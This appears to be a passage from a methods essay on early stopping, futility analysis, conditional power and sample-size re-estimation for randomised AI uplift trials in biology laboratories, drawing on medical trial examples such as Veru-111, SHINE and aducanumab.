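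Simulations avoid the sorting problem because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of preventive drugs, assuming that about half the drugs did nothing. Each trial had one look, with a boundary of 2.782. The trials that stopped had a median of 72 events, and the true reduction in risk was roughly two-thirds of the observed one. The direction of the observed effect was usually right, since fewer than 1% of these trials involved a harmful drug.

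Liu and Garrison also found that a stricter boundary slightly reduced the overestimate, which seems to contradict the table above. The true effect is fixed in the table but varied across their trials, and when it varies, trials that cross a stricter boundary are more likely to have a large true effect.

They concluded that a trial needs about 250 events to keep the overestimate below 5 percentage points of risk reduction. That number depends on assumptions about heart drugs, so it shouldn't be copied into an uplift protocol. Still, the example trial stopped with 15 successes, and it could not have reached 250 even if all 152 planned participants had succeeded.

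### Corrected intervals and estimates

The simplest remedy is a repeated confidence interval, which replaces the usual 1.96 with the stopping boundary:

estimate ± c × SE

In the example, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 6.6 to 40.8 points. The repeated interval is 4.7 to 42.7 points with Pocock's boundary and −0.7 to 48.1 with O'Brien and Fleming's. These limits are approximate because there are so few successes. The team can also reject any margin below the repeated interval's lower end without spending more alpha.

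Robertson and colleagues simulated trials based on MUSEC. Among the trials that stopped at the first look, the ordinary confidence interval contained the true effect only 90.7% of the time. The repeated confidence interval contained it 99.5% of the time but was about 50% wider.

A median-unbiased estimate would be too high as often as too low if the trial were repeated many times. The usual version ranks any result that stops the trial at the first look as stronger evidence than any result from a later look. It therefore doesn't correct the estimate from a trial that stops at the first look, and the example's estimate stays at 23.7 points. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, an online guide to adaptive trials, shows this in a reanalysis of RATPAC, a British trial of a rapid heart test. The raw and median-unbiased estimates at the first look are both 16.1 points. The actual trial continued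 until its funding ended, and the difference grew to 18.8 points, so an early estimate isn't always too high.

Conditional estimates do account for the trial having stopped early. One version inverts the formula above to find the true uplift at which the average estimate from stopped trials would be 23.7 points. The answer is about 5 points if the standard error is 9.1, as in the ordinary z-test, and about 11 if it is 8.7, as in the margin test. An estimate this sensitive to a small technical choice is of little use. Robertson and colleagues found that these methods perform worst when a result only just crosses the boundary, and can produce intervals that extend below −100 percentage points. A "penalised" version they tested was much more stable.

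*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends a Bayesian approach, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of which effects were plausible beforehand. If the team had expected an uplift of around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate would shrink from 23.7 to about 13 points. This figure is sensible, but a developer and its critics may want different priors, so the team should fix one in the protocol.

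Few medical trials correct their estimates for early stopping. Robertson and colleagues (2023) cite a review of 46 group sequential trials that stopped early, of which only three reported using a correction. But *FDA's E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials (2025)*, a draft international guideline, says that trials with adaptive designs usually need special methods of estimation. For an uplift study, the best main result is the repeated confidence interval, reported with the raw estimate and a warning that the raw estimate is probably too high.

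### Whether to stop

Medical monitoring boards often stop a successful trial early so that patients in the control arm can get the treatment too. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, who are cancer researchers, argue that for deadly diseases, treating these patients sooner matters more than knowing the exact size of the benefit. In an uplift study, working without a chatbot doesn't harm anyone in the control arm. The urgency comes from the risk to people outside the trial, whom someone using the model might hurt.

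An early result lets the developer strengthen safeguards while the model is still in wide use. Stopping also frees the laboratory and its staff to test the model's successor. If the team expects the model to be retired before the second half of the trial is complete, these benefits probably outweigh the loss of precision.

The main reason to continue is to learn how large the uplift is. An interval from 4.7 to 42.7 points includes both uplifts that would be a minor concern and uplifts that would be alarming. If the success rates stayed the same until all 76 people per arm had finished, the repeated interval with Pocock's boundary would narrow to 10.3–37.1 points, enough to reject a margin of 10.

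Results may also differ on later tasks. In the Active Site trial, the LLM arm did better at cell culture but slightly worse at molecular cloning. A trial that stopped once the cell culture result was clear would have missed the cloning result. Stopping early also loses data on secondary outcomes, such as how participants used the model or where they got stuck, which may be what a developer most needs to design a safeguard. A developer can also dismiss a short trial more easily if its result is unwelcome.

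An uplift team can often act on a clear result without stopping the trial. When the result crosses the stopping boundary, an independent committee can tell the people responsible for safeguards, and the developer can tighten the public product while the trial continues with the original snapshot. This is harder to justify in medicine, where continuing means withholding a treatment that works. However, a sudden change to the public safeguards may reveal the interim result to the trial's staff and participants, who might then behave differently. The protocol should therefore describe the arrangement, and the staff who judge the outcomes should remain blinded.

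### The Veru-111 trial

A trial can cross its stopping boundary and still fail to convince the people who have to act on its results. One example is the trial of Veru-111 (sabizabulin) in adults hospitalized with moderate to severe COVID-19. It assigned two patients to the drug for each one on placebo, and the main outcome was death within 60 days. PANDA gives the trial's history.

The sponsor had planned for 300 patients, with an interim analysis after 150. On 29 March 2022, when 198 had enrolled, it cut the planned total to 210. The same 150 patients now represented 71.4% of the information instead of 50%, and the p-value threshold for stopping rose from 0.003 to 0.016. The analysis took place ten days later and met the new threshold, and the independent monitoring committee recommended stopping.

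Both thresholds match an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, so the arithmetic was sound. But the change came so late that outsiders had to trust that nobody involved knew how the arms compared. The late change also left little to gain from stopping, since the trial had randomised 204 of its 210 patients by the end.

Among those 204 patients, 78.4% of the drug arm and 58.6% of the placebo arm were alive at day 60. The adjusted difference was 19.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 5.8 to 32.2. The sponsor hoped for emergency authorisation, but the FDA told its advisory committee that it had doubts. The trial was small for its field, and an unusually high share of the placebo arm had died. The arms differed in their other treatments and in how long patients had been in hospital before joining. Similar drugs had failed against COVID-19.

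Most of these objections would apply to the hypothetical uplift trial. Only three of its 38 control participants succeeded, and a critic could reasonably ask whether that group was unusually weak or unlucky. If six had succeeded, the difference would have been 15.8 points and z would have been about 1.6, too low to stop under either boundary.

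## Stopping early for futility

Teams also stop trials early for futility, which means that a trial is unlikely to reach its objective, usually a statistically significant result, if it continues. Stopping then saves money and participants' time. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, cite a British study in which a single futility check could have correctly stopped 10 of 33 publicly funded trials that instead ran to completion.

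After a trial stops for futility, people may conclude that the model provides no uplift, that any uplift is too small to worry about, or that the trial was inconclusive. No trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, because a confidence interval always has some width. A trial can show that uplift is below a level of concern, but only if the whole interval is below that level. For example, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) reports that SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, stopped for futility after 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients, when 20.5% of the intensive arm and 21.6% of the standard arm had done well. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to 4 percentage points, so a large benefit was very unlikely.

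Other trials stop without producing much evidence. ACTIV-4B tested anti-clotting drugs in outpatients with COVID-19, and its planners expected 4% to 8% of the control arm to die or have a serious complication. After 558 patients had started treatment, only five across all four arms had died or had a serious complication. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, call this operational futility, because the trial could no longer determine whether the drugs worked.

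Small uplift studies are often too imprecise to show whether a model helps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic with groups of 8 to 10 people. If nobody in a group of ten succeeds at a task, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still 26%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that its pilot study lacked the power for statistically significant results. Even in the much larger Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates with and without LLM access ran from 0.24 to 2.62 on the primary outcome, so access might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

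Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend asking both whether a null result is likely and whether it would be informative. To answer the second question, they repeat the original power calculation with the success rate observed so far. If power is low, the team can stop the trial or, if it has the resources, enlarge it.

### Conditional power

Conditional power is the probability of a significant final result, given the data so far and an assumed true effect. Statisticians calculate it from the running total of evidence, B(t) = √t · Z(t). They treat this total as Brownian motion, a random path that drifts upward at a rate θ if the AI model helps. As before, θ is the average z-statistic at the end of the trial.

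Suppose that the running total is b at information fraction t. The final z-statistic will be b plus whatever the remaining participants add. Their contribution is independent of the earlier data and has a normal distribution with mean θ(1 − t) and variance 1 − t. The trial succeeds if the total exceeds the final threshold c, so

CP = Φ( [b + θ(1 − t) − c] / √(1 − t) )

Active Site's planning figures show how much the answer depends on θ. The team planned a one-sided test at the 5% level, so c is 1.645, and the planned effect of 21.6 points corresponds to a θ of about 2.90. If a look at t = 0.5 found the same success rate in both arms, b would be 0. The real trial had no such look.

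If the planned effect is real, conditional power is

Φ( [0 + 2.90 × 0.5 − 1.645] / √0.5 ) = Φ(−0.28) ≈ 39%

If the observed trend continues, θ is 0 and conditional power is

Φ( [0 + 0 − 1.645] / √0.5 ) = Φ(−2.33) ≈ 1%

In both cases, the second half of the trial has to produce a z-statistic of at least 2.33 on its own to make up for the first half. With the planned effect, the second half's z-statistic would average 2.05, so 2.33 would be only slightly above average. With no effect, it would average 0 and reach 2.33 about 1 time in 100.

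Neither assumption is fully believable. If the planned effect were real, the LLM arm would be tied or behind at halfway in only about 2% of trials, so the data already cast doubt on that effect. But the observed difference of zero, with a standard error of about 10.5 points, is too imprecise to predict the second half well.

### Which effect to assume

LUME-Lung 2, a trial of adding the drug nintedanib to chemotherapy for lung cancer, shows how the observed trend can mislead a futility analysis. At 48.5% of the planned information, conditional power under the observed trend was 10.3%, below the trial's threshold of 20%, and the monitoring board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the planned effect was 62% at that point. Sixteen months later, the final analysis, with more follow-up, found that the drug had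 significantly delayed the disease's progression (p = 0.0435). Chance may explain part of the reversal. Another part may come from a change in who assessed the patients, since the interim analysis relied on the investigators and the final one on central reviewers.

They recommend using the planned effect for the main calculation because using the observed trend reduces power too much. In a trial with 90% power and six equally spaced looks, stopping whenever conditional power under the observed trend drops below 20% reduces power to 69%. Using the planned effect with the same threshold keeps power at or above 87.5%, however often the team looks.

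*A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* is more favourable to the observed trend. It suggests that teams wishing to stop early use that trend after about 30% of participants have finished. As a compromise, it suggests assuming an optimistic confidence limit for the effect and checking for futility after 60–70% have finished. In an uplift study, missing real uplift is usually worse than running too long, which favours assuming the planned effect or using the compromise.

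Predictive power averages conditional power over all the effects that remain plausible, so the team doesn't have to choose a single one. The team starts with a prior and updates it with the interim data to determine how plausible each effect is. *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities* (Hagar, Golchi and Klein, 2025) describes how to calculate predictive power by simulation. The team draws a plausible effect, generates data for the missing participants, analyses the completed trial, and repeats this many times. Predictive power is the share of simulated trials that succeed. In the Active Site example, it is 5% with a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible beforehand, and 14% with a prior centred on the planned 21.6 points, with a standard deviation half that size.

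Reverse conditional power is the share of trials with interim results as poor as those observed, among trials that finish exactly at the significance threshold. Calculating it requires no assumption about the true effect. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping if it is 2.5% or less, and they show that this rule reduces power very little.

### Beta spending

A beta-spending function controls false negatives across the looks, as an alpha-spending function controls false positives. Beta is the probability of missing the planned effect, or 1 minus the power. The team decides in advance how much of beta it may use by each information fraction. It then sets a lower boundary at each look so that, if the planned effect is real, the probability of having crossed a lower boundary by then without first crossing an upper one equals the beta allowed so far. The two boundaries meet at the final look,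 so the trial ends with a clear decision.

Teams can use the O'Brien-Fleming-type formula with beta in place of alpha:

β*(t) = 2[1 − Φ(z_{β/2} / √t)]

This is less cautious for futility than for benefit because beta is usually larger than alpha. By halfway through the trial, the team may use 20% of a beta of 10%, but only 6% of an alpha of 2.5%.

More aggressive spending allows earlier stops but requires a larger trial. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues compare cautious and aggressive spending for a trial with four looks and 85% power. With cautious spending, the trial stops at the first look if the z-statistic is −1.06 or lower. With aggressive spending, it stops there if z is 0.27 or lower, so it can stop even when the treatment is slightly ahead. The aggressive design also needs about 34% more participants.

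The measures disagree about the hypothetical Active Site look, at which both arms have the same success rate:

| Measure at halfway | Value | Threshold for stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power, planned effect (21.6 points) | 39% | 20% | Continue |
| Conditional power, upper end of 80% interval (13.5 points) | 15% | 20% | Stop |
| Conditional power, observed trend (0 points) | 1% | 20% | Stop |
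| Predictive power, flat prior | 5% | 20% | Stop |
| Reverse conditional power | 5% | 2.5% | Continue |
| O'Brien-Fleming-type beta spending | z = 0 | z ≈ 0 | Borderline |

Predictive power with a flat prior and reverse conditional power have the same formula, so those two rows differ only in threshold. The threshold varies even for predictive power alone, and *The Stroke Hyperglycemia Insulin Network Effort (SHINE) trial*, a case study of an adaptive design for SHINE, sets it at 5%. A team that chose its measure after seeing the data could justify either stopping or continuing, so the protocol should name one measure and one threshold.

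### Binding and non-binding rules

The team must stop the trial if it meets a binding futility rule, but the monitoring committee may overrule a non-binding one. The distinction matters for alpha because some trials that stop for futility would have produced a false positive had they continued.

Suppose the Active Site design had a rule to stop halfway unless the LLM arm was ahead. If the team always obeyed it, the false-positive rate would fall from 5% to about 4.9%. A team with a binding rule could therefore lower the final threshold from 1.645 to 1.632 and bring the rate back to 5%. If it then ignored the rule and continued, the rate would be about 5.1%. With a non-binding rule, the team keeps the threshold at 1.645, and the false-positive rate stays at or below 5% whether or not the team follows the rule.

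Following this rule would reduce power by about half a percentage point if the planned effect is real. If there is no uplift, the trial would have about a 50% chance of stopping at the halfway point and would use about 56 people per arm on average instead of 75. That saving is worth the small loss of power, and almost none of it depends on making the rule binding.

*A gentle introduction to group sequential design* describes a depression drug trial that used a non-binding futility rule. The trial stopped with 59 of 134 planned patients, when the one-sided p-value was 0.77, above the futility threshold of 0.59. Following the rule reduced the false-positive rate from the planned 10% to 9.65%.

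*Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* (Li, Herrmann and Rauch, 2020) explains that non-binding rules are more common because a committee has to consider safety and new evidence from outside the trial. For an uplift study, that evidence might be the release of a successor model or a change in the current model's safeguards. The paper also warns that any limit on lost power holds only for the effect assumed in the calculation, and that far more power can be lost if the true effect is smaller. It therefore recommends basing the calculation on the smallest effect that matters instead of the expected one.

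### When futility is read as reassurance

A mistaken futility stop in misuse research can lead a developer to believe that a model needs fewer safeguards, whereas in medicine it can deprive patients of a useful drug.

Suppose LLM access raises success by 10 points, which a government might well consider serious. Under Active Site's planning assumptions, the LLM arm would be level with or behind the control arm at the halfway point in about 17% of trials. If all those trials stopped then, their average estimate would be a drop in success of about 6 points. Walter and colleagues describe the same bias in medicine, where trials that stop for futility tend to underestimate the treatment effect, sometimes substantially.

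If both arms have the same success rate at the halfway point, conditional power for a 10-point effect is only 8%. But the trial had only 38% power to detect that effect when it began. Low conditional power can therefore result as much from an underpowered trial as from a model that provides little uplift, and readers can't tell these apart if they are told only that the trial "stopped for futility".

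Reports of medical trials often leave out the information needed to judge whether stopping for futility was justified. Of the 52 futility-stopped trials that Walter and colleagues reviewed, 30 had not defined a stopping rule in advance. The reviewers could calculate conditional power themselves for 25 trials. Under the observed trend, it was below 15% in 23 of them. Under the planned effect, it was below 15% in only eight and above 50% in six. The reviewers also describe a "freezing" effect, in which a disappointing result discourages further studies of the same question.

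Such an effect would be particularly harmful if people applied the result to a successor model. Hong and colleagues caution that even their completed trial may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs outperformed experts on several benchmarks of computer-based biology tasks, so a disappointing laboratory trial provides little evidence about other parts of the work.

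A report of a futility stop should include the model snapshot, the stopping rule and how much uplift is still consistent with the data. For the hypothetical halfway look, the 95% interval would run from about −21 to 21 points. It is more accurate to write "We stopped because we were unlikely to detect uplift, and we cannot rule out an increase of 20 points" than "we found no uplift", although the first wording is much less reassuring.

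### Ruling out a level of uplift

A safer rule is to stop only when the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Boris Freidlin and colleagues proposed a version for medical trials, which stops a trial for lack of benefit if the 95% confidence interval excludes the effect the trial was designed to detect. *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* reports that this rule lowers power by about one percentage point. With three interim looks and no true effect, trials stopped on average after 64% or 70% of the information, depending on their planned power. *The Ketamine Trial for Acute Suicidality (KETA)*, a trial protocol, applies the rule at 50% and 75% of the data but not at 25%, because the sample is too small at that point.

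In an uplift trial, ruling out the planned effect is not enough to justify stopping if smaller effects are also dangerous. In the halfway example, the upper limit of 21 points is just below the planned 21.6, so Freidlin's rule would allow the trial to stop even though an uplift of 15 points would still be possible.

The team should instead choose a level of concern M and stop when the upper confidence limit is below it:

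(p₁ − p₀) + z × SE < M

This requires far more data. The table assumes that 18.8% of both arms succeed, as Active Site planned for its control arm, and uses a one-sided 95% limit at a single analysis. The middle column gives the sample size needed if the observed difference is exactly zero. The last column allows for chance differences and gives the sample size needed for a 90% probability of ruling out M when there is no true uplift.

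| Level of concern | People per arm, observed difference of zero | People per arm, 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 21.6 points | 18 | 57 |
| 15 points | 37 | 117 |
| 10 points | 83 | 262 |
| 5 points | 331 | 1,046 |

Even if both arms had the same success rate, a completed trial with 75 people per arm could not rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points. Halving the uplift that would cause concern quadruples the sample size needed to rule it out.

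Stopping early can reduce the number of participants a trial needs. With 262 people per arm, a 10-point level of concern and an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary, a trial of a model with no uplift would have about a one-in-three chance of stopping at the halfway point. Without such a boundary, a team that checked the results repeatedly would falsely rule out dangerous uplift too often.

Drug regulators have used this approach for safety. From 2008, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for cardiovascular risk was below 1.8 times the control risk before approval, and eventually below 1.3 times. Ruling out 1.8 with 90% power takes about 122 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, while ruling out 1.3 takes about 611. *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* describes TECOS, a trial of the drug sitagliptin that planned to collect about 611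 events over six years. The resulting interval was 0.88 to 1.09, well below 1.3.

The FDA later proposed to drop the uniform requirement. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, an agency official said the trials had shown no excess risk of this kind from the new drugs. Repeated negative results for AI models would justify less confidence, because each new model is usually more capable than those already tested.

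AI developers have also had to act without ruling out uplift. Anthropic says it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Under this approach, an inconclusive trial leaves the safeguards in place. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of a later system card, Anthropic's February 2026 policy places less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds. An upper limit on uplift would still be useful in a broader risk assessment.

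### Effects that appear late

Conditional power assumes that the effect is the same before and after the interim analysis. In an uplift study, the effect could grow as participants learn which questions to ask, when to upload a photograph and when to distrust an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often outperformed novices using LLMs, so those novices had room to improve.

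The Active Site trial shows little sign of such growth. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the LLM arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This evidence is indirect, because beliefs can be wrong and struggling participants may have used the models more.

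The timing of the tasks is a greater problem for an early look. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and RNA quantification became available only at session 23 of 39. If participants start in cohorts, a futility analysis should include only those who have had their full eight weeks and should use the primary outcome instead of an early milestone.

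A changing treatment creates a similar difficulty. Biogen ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. It stopped both in March 2019 after a planned futility analysis, which pooled their data according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that six months later, Biogen announced that the high-dose group in EMERGE had met its main goal after all.

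Changes to the protocol during the trials had allowed more patients to reach the highest dose. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE received full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE, and that the investigators suggested this difference might explain why the trials disagreed. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. But an uplift trial that gives participants new models as they come out clearly risks stopping too early, because conditional power under the observed trend assumes that later results will resemble those from the older models. Such a trial should not stop for futility just after an upgrade.

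### Stopping because the model is outdated

Even a well-run trial that is likely to succeed may not be worth finishing if the developer has replaced the model and withdrawn the old version, because a precise estimate of the old version's uplift may no longer affect any decision. Conditional power measures only the chance of a significant result, so it doesn't account for this problem.

In the halfway example, the team has 75 more participants to recruit. If it continues testing the old model, it has a 39% chance of a significant result, even if the planned effect is real. If it uses those participants for a new trial of the successor, with 37 or 38 per arm, it has about a 66% chance of detecting an effect of the same size. The new trial would be small and would take extra resources to start, but it would test a model that people are using.

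The case for stopping early is strongest when the interim results show little or no uplift and the old model has gone out of use. It is weaker if the old model remains available. Developers can't recall a model after publishing its weights, for example, so its uplift may matter for years. The case is also weaker if the interim results suggest that the model helps, because that finding would still matter after a successor came out.

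The people who decide that the model is outdated should preferably not know the results by arm, as with a look forced by a release. Otherwise they could cite obsolescence to end a trial with weak results, and the published estimate would tend to be too low. The protocol should therefore treat obsolescence as a separate reason for stopping, with its own criteria, such as the date the developer withdraws the old snapshot. The team should still publish the data with a confidence interval and state that it stopped because the model had been replaced.

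## Changing enrolment during the trial

Stopping a trial early reduces the number of participants only if some have not yet started. Suppose an uplift trial needs 150 people, enrols 10 a week and gives each of them eight weeks in the laboratory, with an interim analysis planned once half the outcomes are in. The 75th person starts 7.5 weeks into the trial and finishes at 15.5 weeks. Enrolment closes at week 15, so everyone has already started by the time the trial could stop.

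The same arithmetic gives a general rule for steady enrolment. Let r be the time an outcome takes divided by the length of the enrolment period. When a share t of the outcomes is in, a share t + r of the participants has enrolled, and stopping avoids enrolling the remaining 1 − t − r. In the example, r is 8/15, or 0.53, so an interim look could reduce enrolment only before t = 0.47.

Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*, calculated how much of a group sequential design's expected saving in participants is lost when outcomes are delayed. If outcomes take more than a quarter of the enrolment period, the trial loses at least half of that saving. Even with two-month outcomes and 24 months of steady enrolment, a design with one interim look loses 21% of its saving and a design with four loses 34%. If enrolment keeps accelerating, the losses rise to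 31% and 47%. One of their cases is a schizophrenia trial that planned to enrol 220 patients in seven months and measure the outcome at 24 weeks. With three equally spaced O'Brien-Fleming analyses, all 220 would have enrolled by the first analysis, six more than a trial without interim looks would have needed.

Delay reduces the time saved by stopping early less than it reduces the saving in participants. In the example, a trial that stops at the interim look gives its answer at week 15.5 instead of week 23. If the model may be replaced within months, saving those 7.5 weeks could easily matter more than reducing the number of participants.

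Slowing enrolment to protect the saving would therefore be a mistake. To bring r down to 0.25, the team would have to spread enrolment over 32 weeks. It would then have only half of the outcomes by week 24, a week after the faster trial had collected all of them. A shorter task, like the one in Amazon's study, is a better remedy, provided the experts grade the results quickly.

### Participants still in progress

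When a team stops enrolling, some participants are still working in the laboratory, and their results may contradict the decision to stop. Hampson and Jennison (2013), in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, illustrate this with a cholesterol trial that has about 16 patients awaiting results at each interim analysis. Suppose the trial stops because z reaches 2.4, above the boundary of 2.3, but z falls to 2.1 once those patients' results are in. It is then unclear whether the investigators can claim a benefit.

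Hampson and Jennison separate the decision to stop enrolling from the test of the treatment. At an interim look, the team decides only whether to enrol more people. If it stops enrolling, it waits for everyone already enrolled to finish, then compares the complete data with a second threshold. In the alpha-spending version, the team sets this threshold so that, if there is no uplift, a promising interim result that later fails is as likely as an unpromising one that later succeeds. These reversals cancel out, so the false-positive rate stays within the alpha allotted to that look.

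They work through a trial with at most 96 patients, in which four join each week and outcomes arrive four weeks later. For a moderate effect, it would use about 78 patients on average, compared with 70 if outcomes were immediate and 86 with no interim looks. Across their designs, the saving fell by about half as r rose from 0 to 0.25. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar loss for ordinary designs, so planning for the delay does not eliminate the loss. Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses*, likewise found only limited gains over standard methods and suggest choosing between them on practical grounds.

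When speed matters as well as sample size, Hampson and Jennison's best designs also let the team decide immediately if the result is very clear. If it is borderline, the team waits until the participants already enrolled have finished. This would suit an uplift study whose developer could tighten safeguards straight away.

The team can also learn something from participants who have not finished. Tsiatis and Davidian (2022), in *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials*, use participants' characteristics and partial follow-up to strengthen the evidence at an interim look. Hampson and Jennison similarly use an early outcome that predicts the final one. In an uplift trial, the early outcome might be success at cell culture. But the statistician has to estimate from the data how well early steps predict completion, and nine completions, as in the Active Site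 trial, would provide very little information. In that trial, the LLM arm's lead at intermediate steps did not carry over to completion.

### One batch or successive cohorts

Active Site started everyone at once, so no rule for changing enrolment partway through could have affected its trial. The table compares four ways of giving 150 people eight weeks each in a laboratory, assuming staff assess outcomes immediately.

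| Schedule | Places needed at once | First 50 outcomes | People enrolled by then | Last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 150 | 150 | Week 8 | 150 | Week 8 |
| Cohorts of 50, starting every four weeks | 100 | Week 8 | 100 | Week 16 |
| Cohorts of 50, one after another | 50 | Week 8 | 50 | Week 24 |
| Ten people a week | 80 | Week 13 | 130 | Week 23 |

Medical trials usually enrol steadily because patients arrive when they fall ill. Uplift studies can choose when their volunteers start. Steady enrolment is a poor choice here because it takes almost as long as consecutive cohorts, needs more places, and commits 130 people before the team has 50 outcomes.

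Cohorts make sense when the laboratory is too small to take everyone at once, or when the team is unsure of its planning assumptions and wants to test them on the first 50 people. Each cohort needs its own control arm, since the staff, volunteers and ordinary search tools may change between cohorts. People who have finished may also tell later participants what worked. A break between cohorts is the natural time to change the size of the trial or add a successor model as a new arm.

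### Blinded sample-size re-estimation

With cohorts, a team can discover early that its trial is the wrong size. The number of people needed per arm is approximately

n = [ z_α √(2p(1 − p)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates in the LLM and control arms and p is their average. For a one-sided alpha of 5% and 90% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282. Active Site's planned rates of 40.4% and 18.8% average 29.6%, and the formula gives 75.

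In blinded re-estimation, the team replaces only the assumed average success rate with the rate observed in both arms combined, so nobody needs to know who was in which arm. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* follows a 1990 proposal by Wittes and Brittain, in which the first participants serve as an internal pilot and remain in the final analysis.

In the Active Site trial, nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, a rate of 5.9% across both arms. If we keep the planned assumption that the LLM arm succeeds 2.15 times as often as the control arm, the rates become about 8.1% for the LLM arm and 3.7% for the control arm. The formula then gives a sample size of about 510 people per arm.

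That figure depends heavily on what the team holds constant. If it keeps the planned odds ratio of 2.9 instead of the planned ratio of success rates, it needs about 310 per arm. It can't keep the planned difference of 21.6 points, because with equal arms and a combined rate of 5.9%, the observed difference could be at most 11.8 points, even if every success were in the LLM arm. The team should therefore specify in the protocol which effect measure it will hold constant.

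If Active Site had begun with a cohort of 50, its planners would have expected about 15 successes and probably seen about three. They would have learned that their expected success rate was too high, but not how many people to enrol. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in 50 is about 1.3% to 16.5%, and the trial would need 2,500 people per arm at the lower rate but only 160 at the higher one.

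A trialist who learns that the trial needs 510 per arm has several options, none of them comfortable:

- **Enlarge the trial.** It would take seven batches of Active Site's size, or more than a year of laboratory work, and the model would almost certainly be replaced before the end.
- **Stop at a limit set in advance.** The protocol of a surgical trial, *Negative pressure wound therapy (NPWT) on closed incisions*, plans for 222 patients and recalculates after 111. If the new total is above 450, the trial stops for futility. An uplift team that did this should report that the trial was infeasible, since the combined rate says little about whether the model helps.
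- **Switch to a more common outcome.** Active Site could have used cell culture, for example. But growing cells is a much smaller achievement than completing the whole sequence, so the switch changes the question.
- **Give later cohorts more time.** Hong and colleagues suggest longer study periods for future trials. This also changes the question, and it delays the answer.
- **Finish as planned.** The team would report a confidence interval and accept that the trial will probably miss a moderate effect.

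When a model will soon be replaced, the best option is probably to switch to a more common outcome that the protocol already names as a fallback. The protocol would also specify the combined success rate that triggers the switch.

Blinded sample size re-estimation usually has little effect on alpha, though *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, a general guide, makes this claim for relatively large samples. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* describes an exception. If the treatment affects a secondary outcome, investigators who know what effect to expect can partly guess the arms from blinded data. In the Active Site trial, where the LLM arm was faster at cell culture, a list of completion dates could have hinted at which participants were in that arm. The person who recalculates the sample size should therefore see only the total number of successes.

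### Why unblinded re-estimation can inflate alpha

The combined success rate can't show whether the planned effect was too optimistic. In unblinded re-estimation, an independent statistician compares the arms and uses the difference to decide how many more participants to enrol. If the team then applies the ordinary z-test to the data from all participants, false positives become more common.

To see why, suppose that the model has no effect and the trial has tested 38 people per arm, with 38 more planned. If the interim z is 1.9, the final z has about a 19% chance of exceeding 1.96. Adding only 10 people per arm raises that chance to about 28%, because the early result then carries more weight in the final z. If the interim z is only 0.5, the chance of a false positive is 1.2% with the planned 38 more people per arm and 2.9% with 380 more. A team that always chose the most favourable size,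 with no upper limit, would raise the one-sided false positive rate from 2.5% to 6.2%. The FDA's draft guideline on adaptive designs also warns that the error rate can more than double.

### Combination tests

Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne published a solution in 1994. The trial team analyses the participants enrolled before and after the change separately, then combines the two results by a rule fixed in advance. Bauer and Köhne's rule multiplies the two p-values. For a one-sided alpha of 2.5% with no early stopping, the combined result is significant if the product is below 0.0038.

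A common alternative, which Schüürhuis and colleagues describe, combines the z-statistics:

Z = (w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

Z₁ comes only from the first stage and Z₂ only from the second. With no uplift, Z₂ follows the standard normal distribution whatever size the team chose for the second stage. If the weights w₁ and w₂ stay fixed, the combined Z is also standard normal, and the usual threshold of 1.96 remains valid.

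Suppose a team plans two stages of 38 people per arm, fixes equal weights for the stages, and uses the interim look only to choose the second stage's sample size. In the first stage, 10 people in the LLM arm and 7 in the control arm succeed, a difference of 7.9 percentage points. The team then triples the second stage to 114 people per arm. In that stage, 33 people in the LLM arm and 21 in the control arm succeed.

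| | LLM arm | Control arm | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 10 of 38 | 7 of 38 | 0.83 | 0.204 |
| Second stage | 33 of 114 | 21 of 114 | 1.87 | 0.031 |
| Everyone, ordinary z-test | 43 of 152 | 28 of 152 | 2.03 | 0.021 |
| Combination test, equal weights | | | 1.91 | 0.028 |

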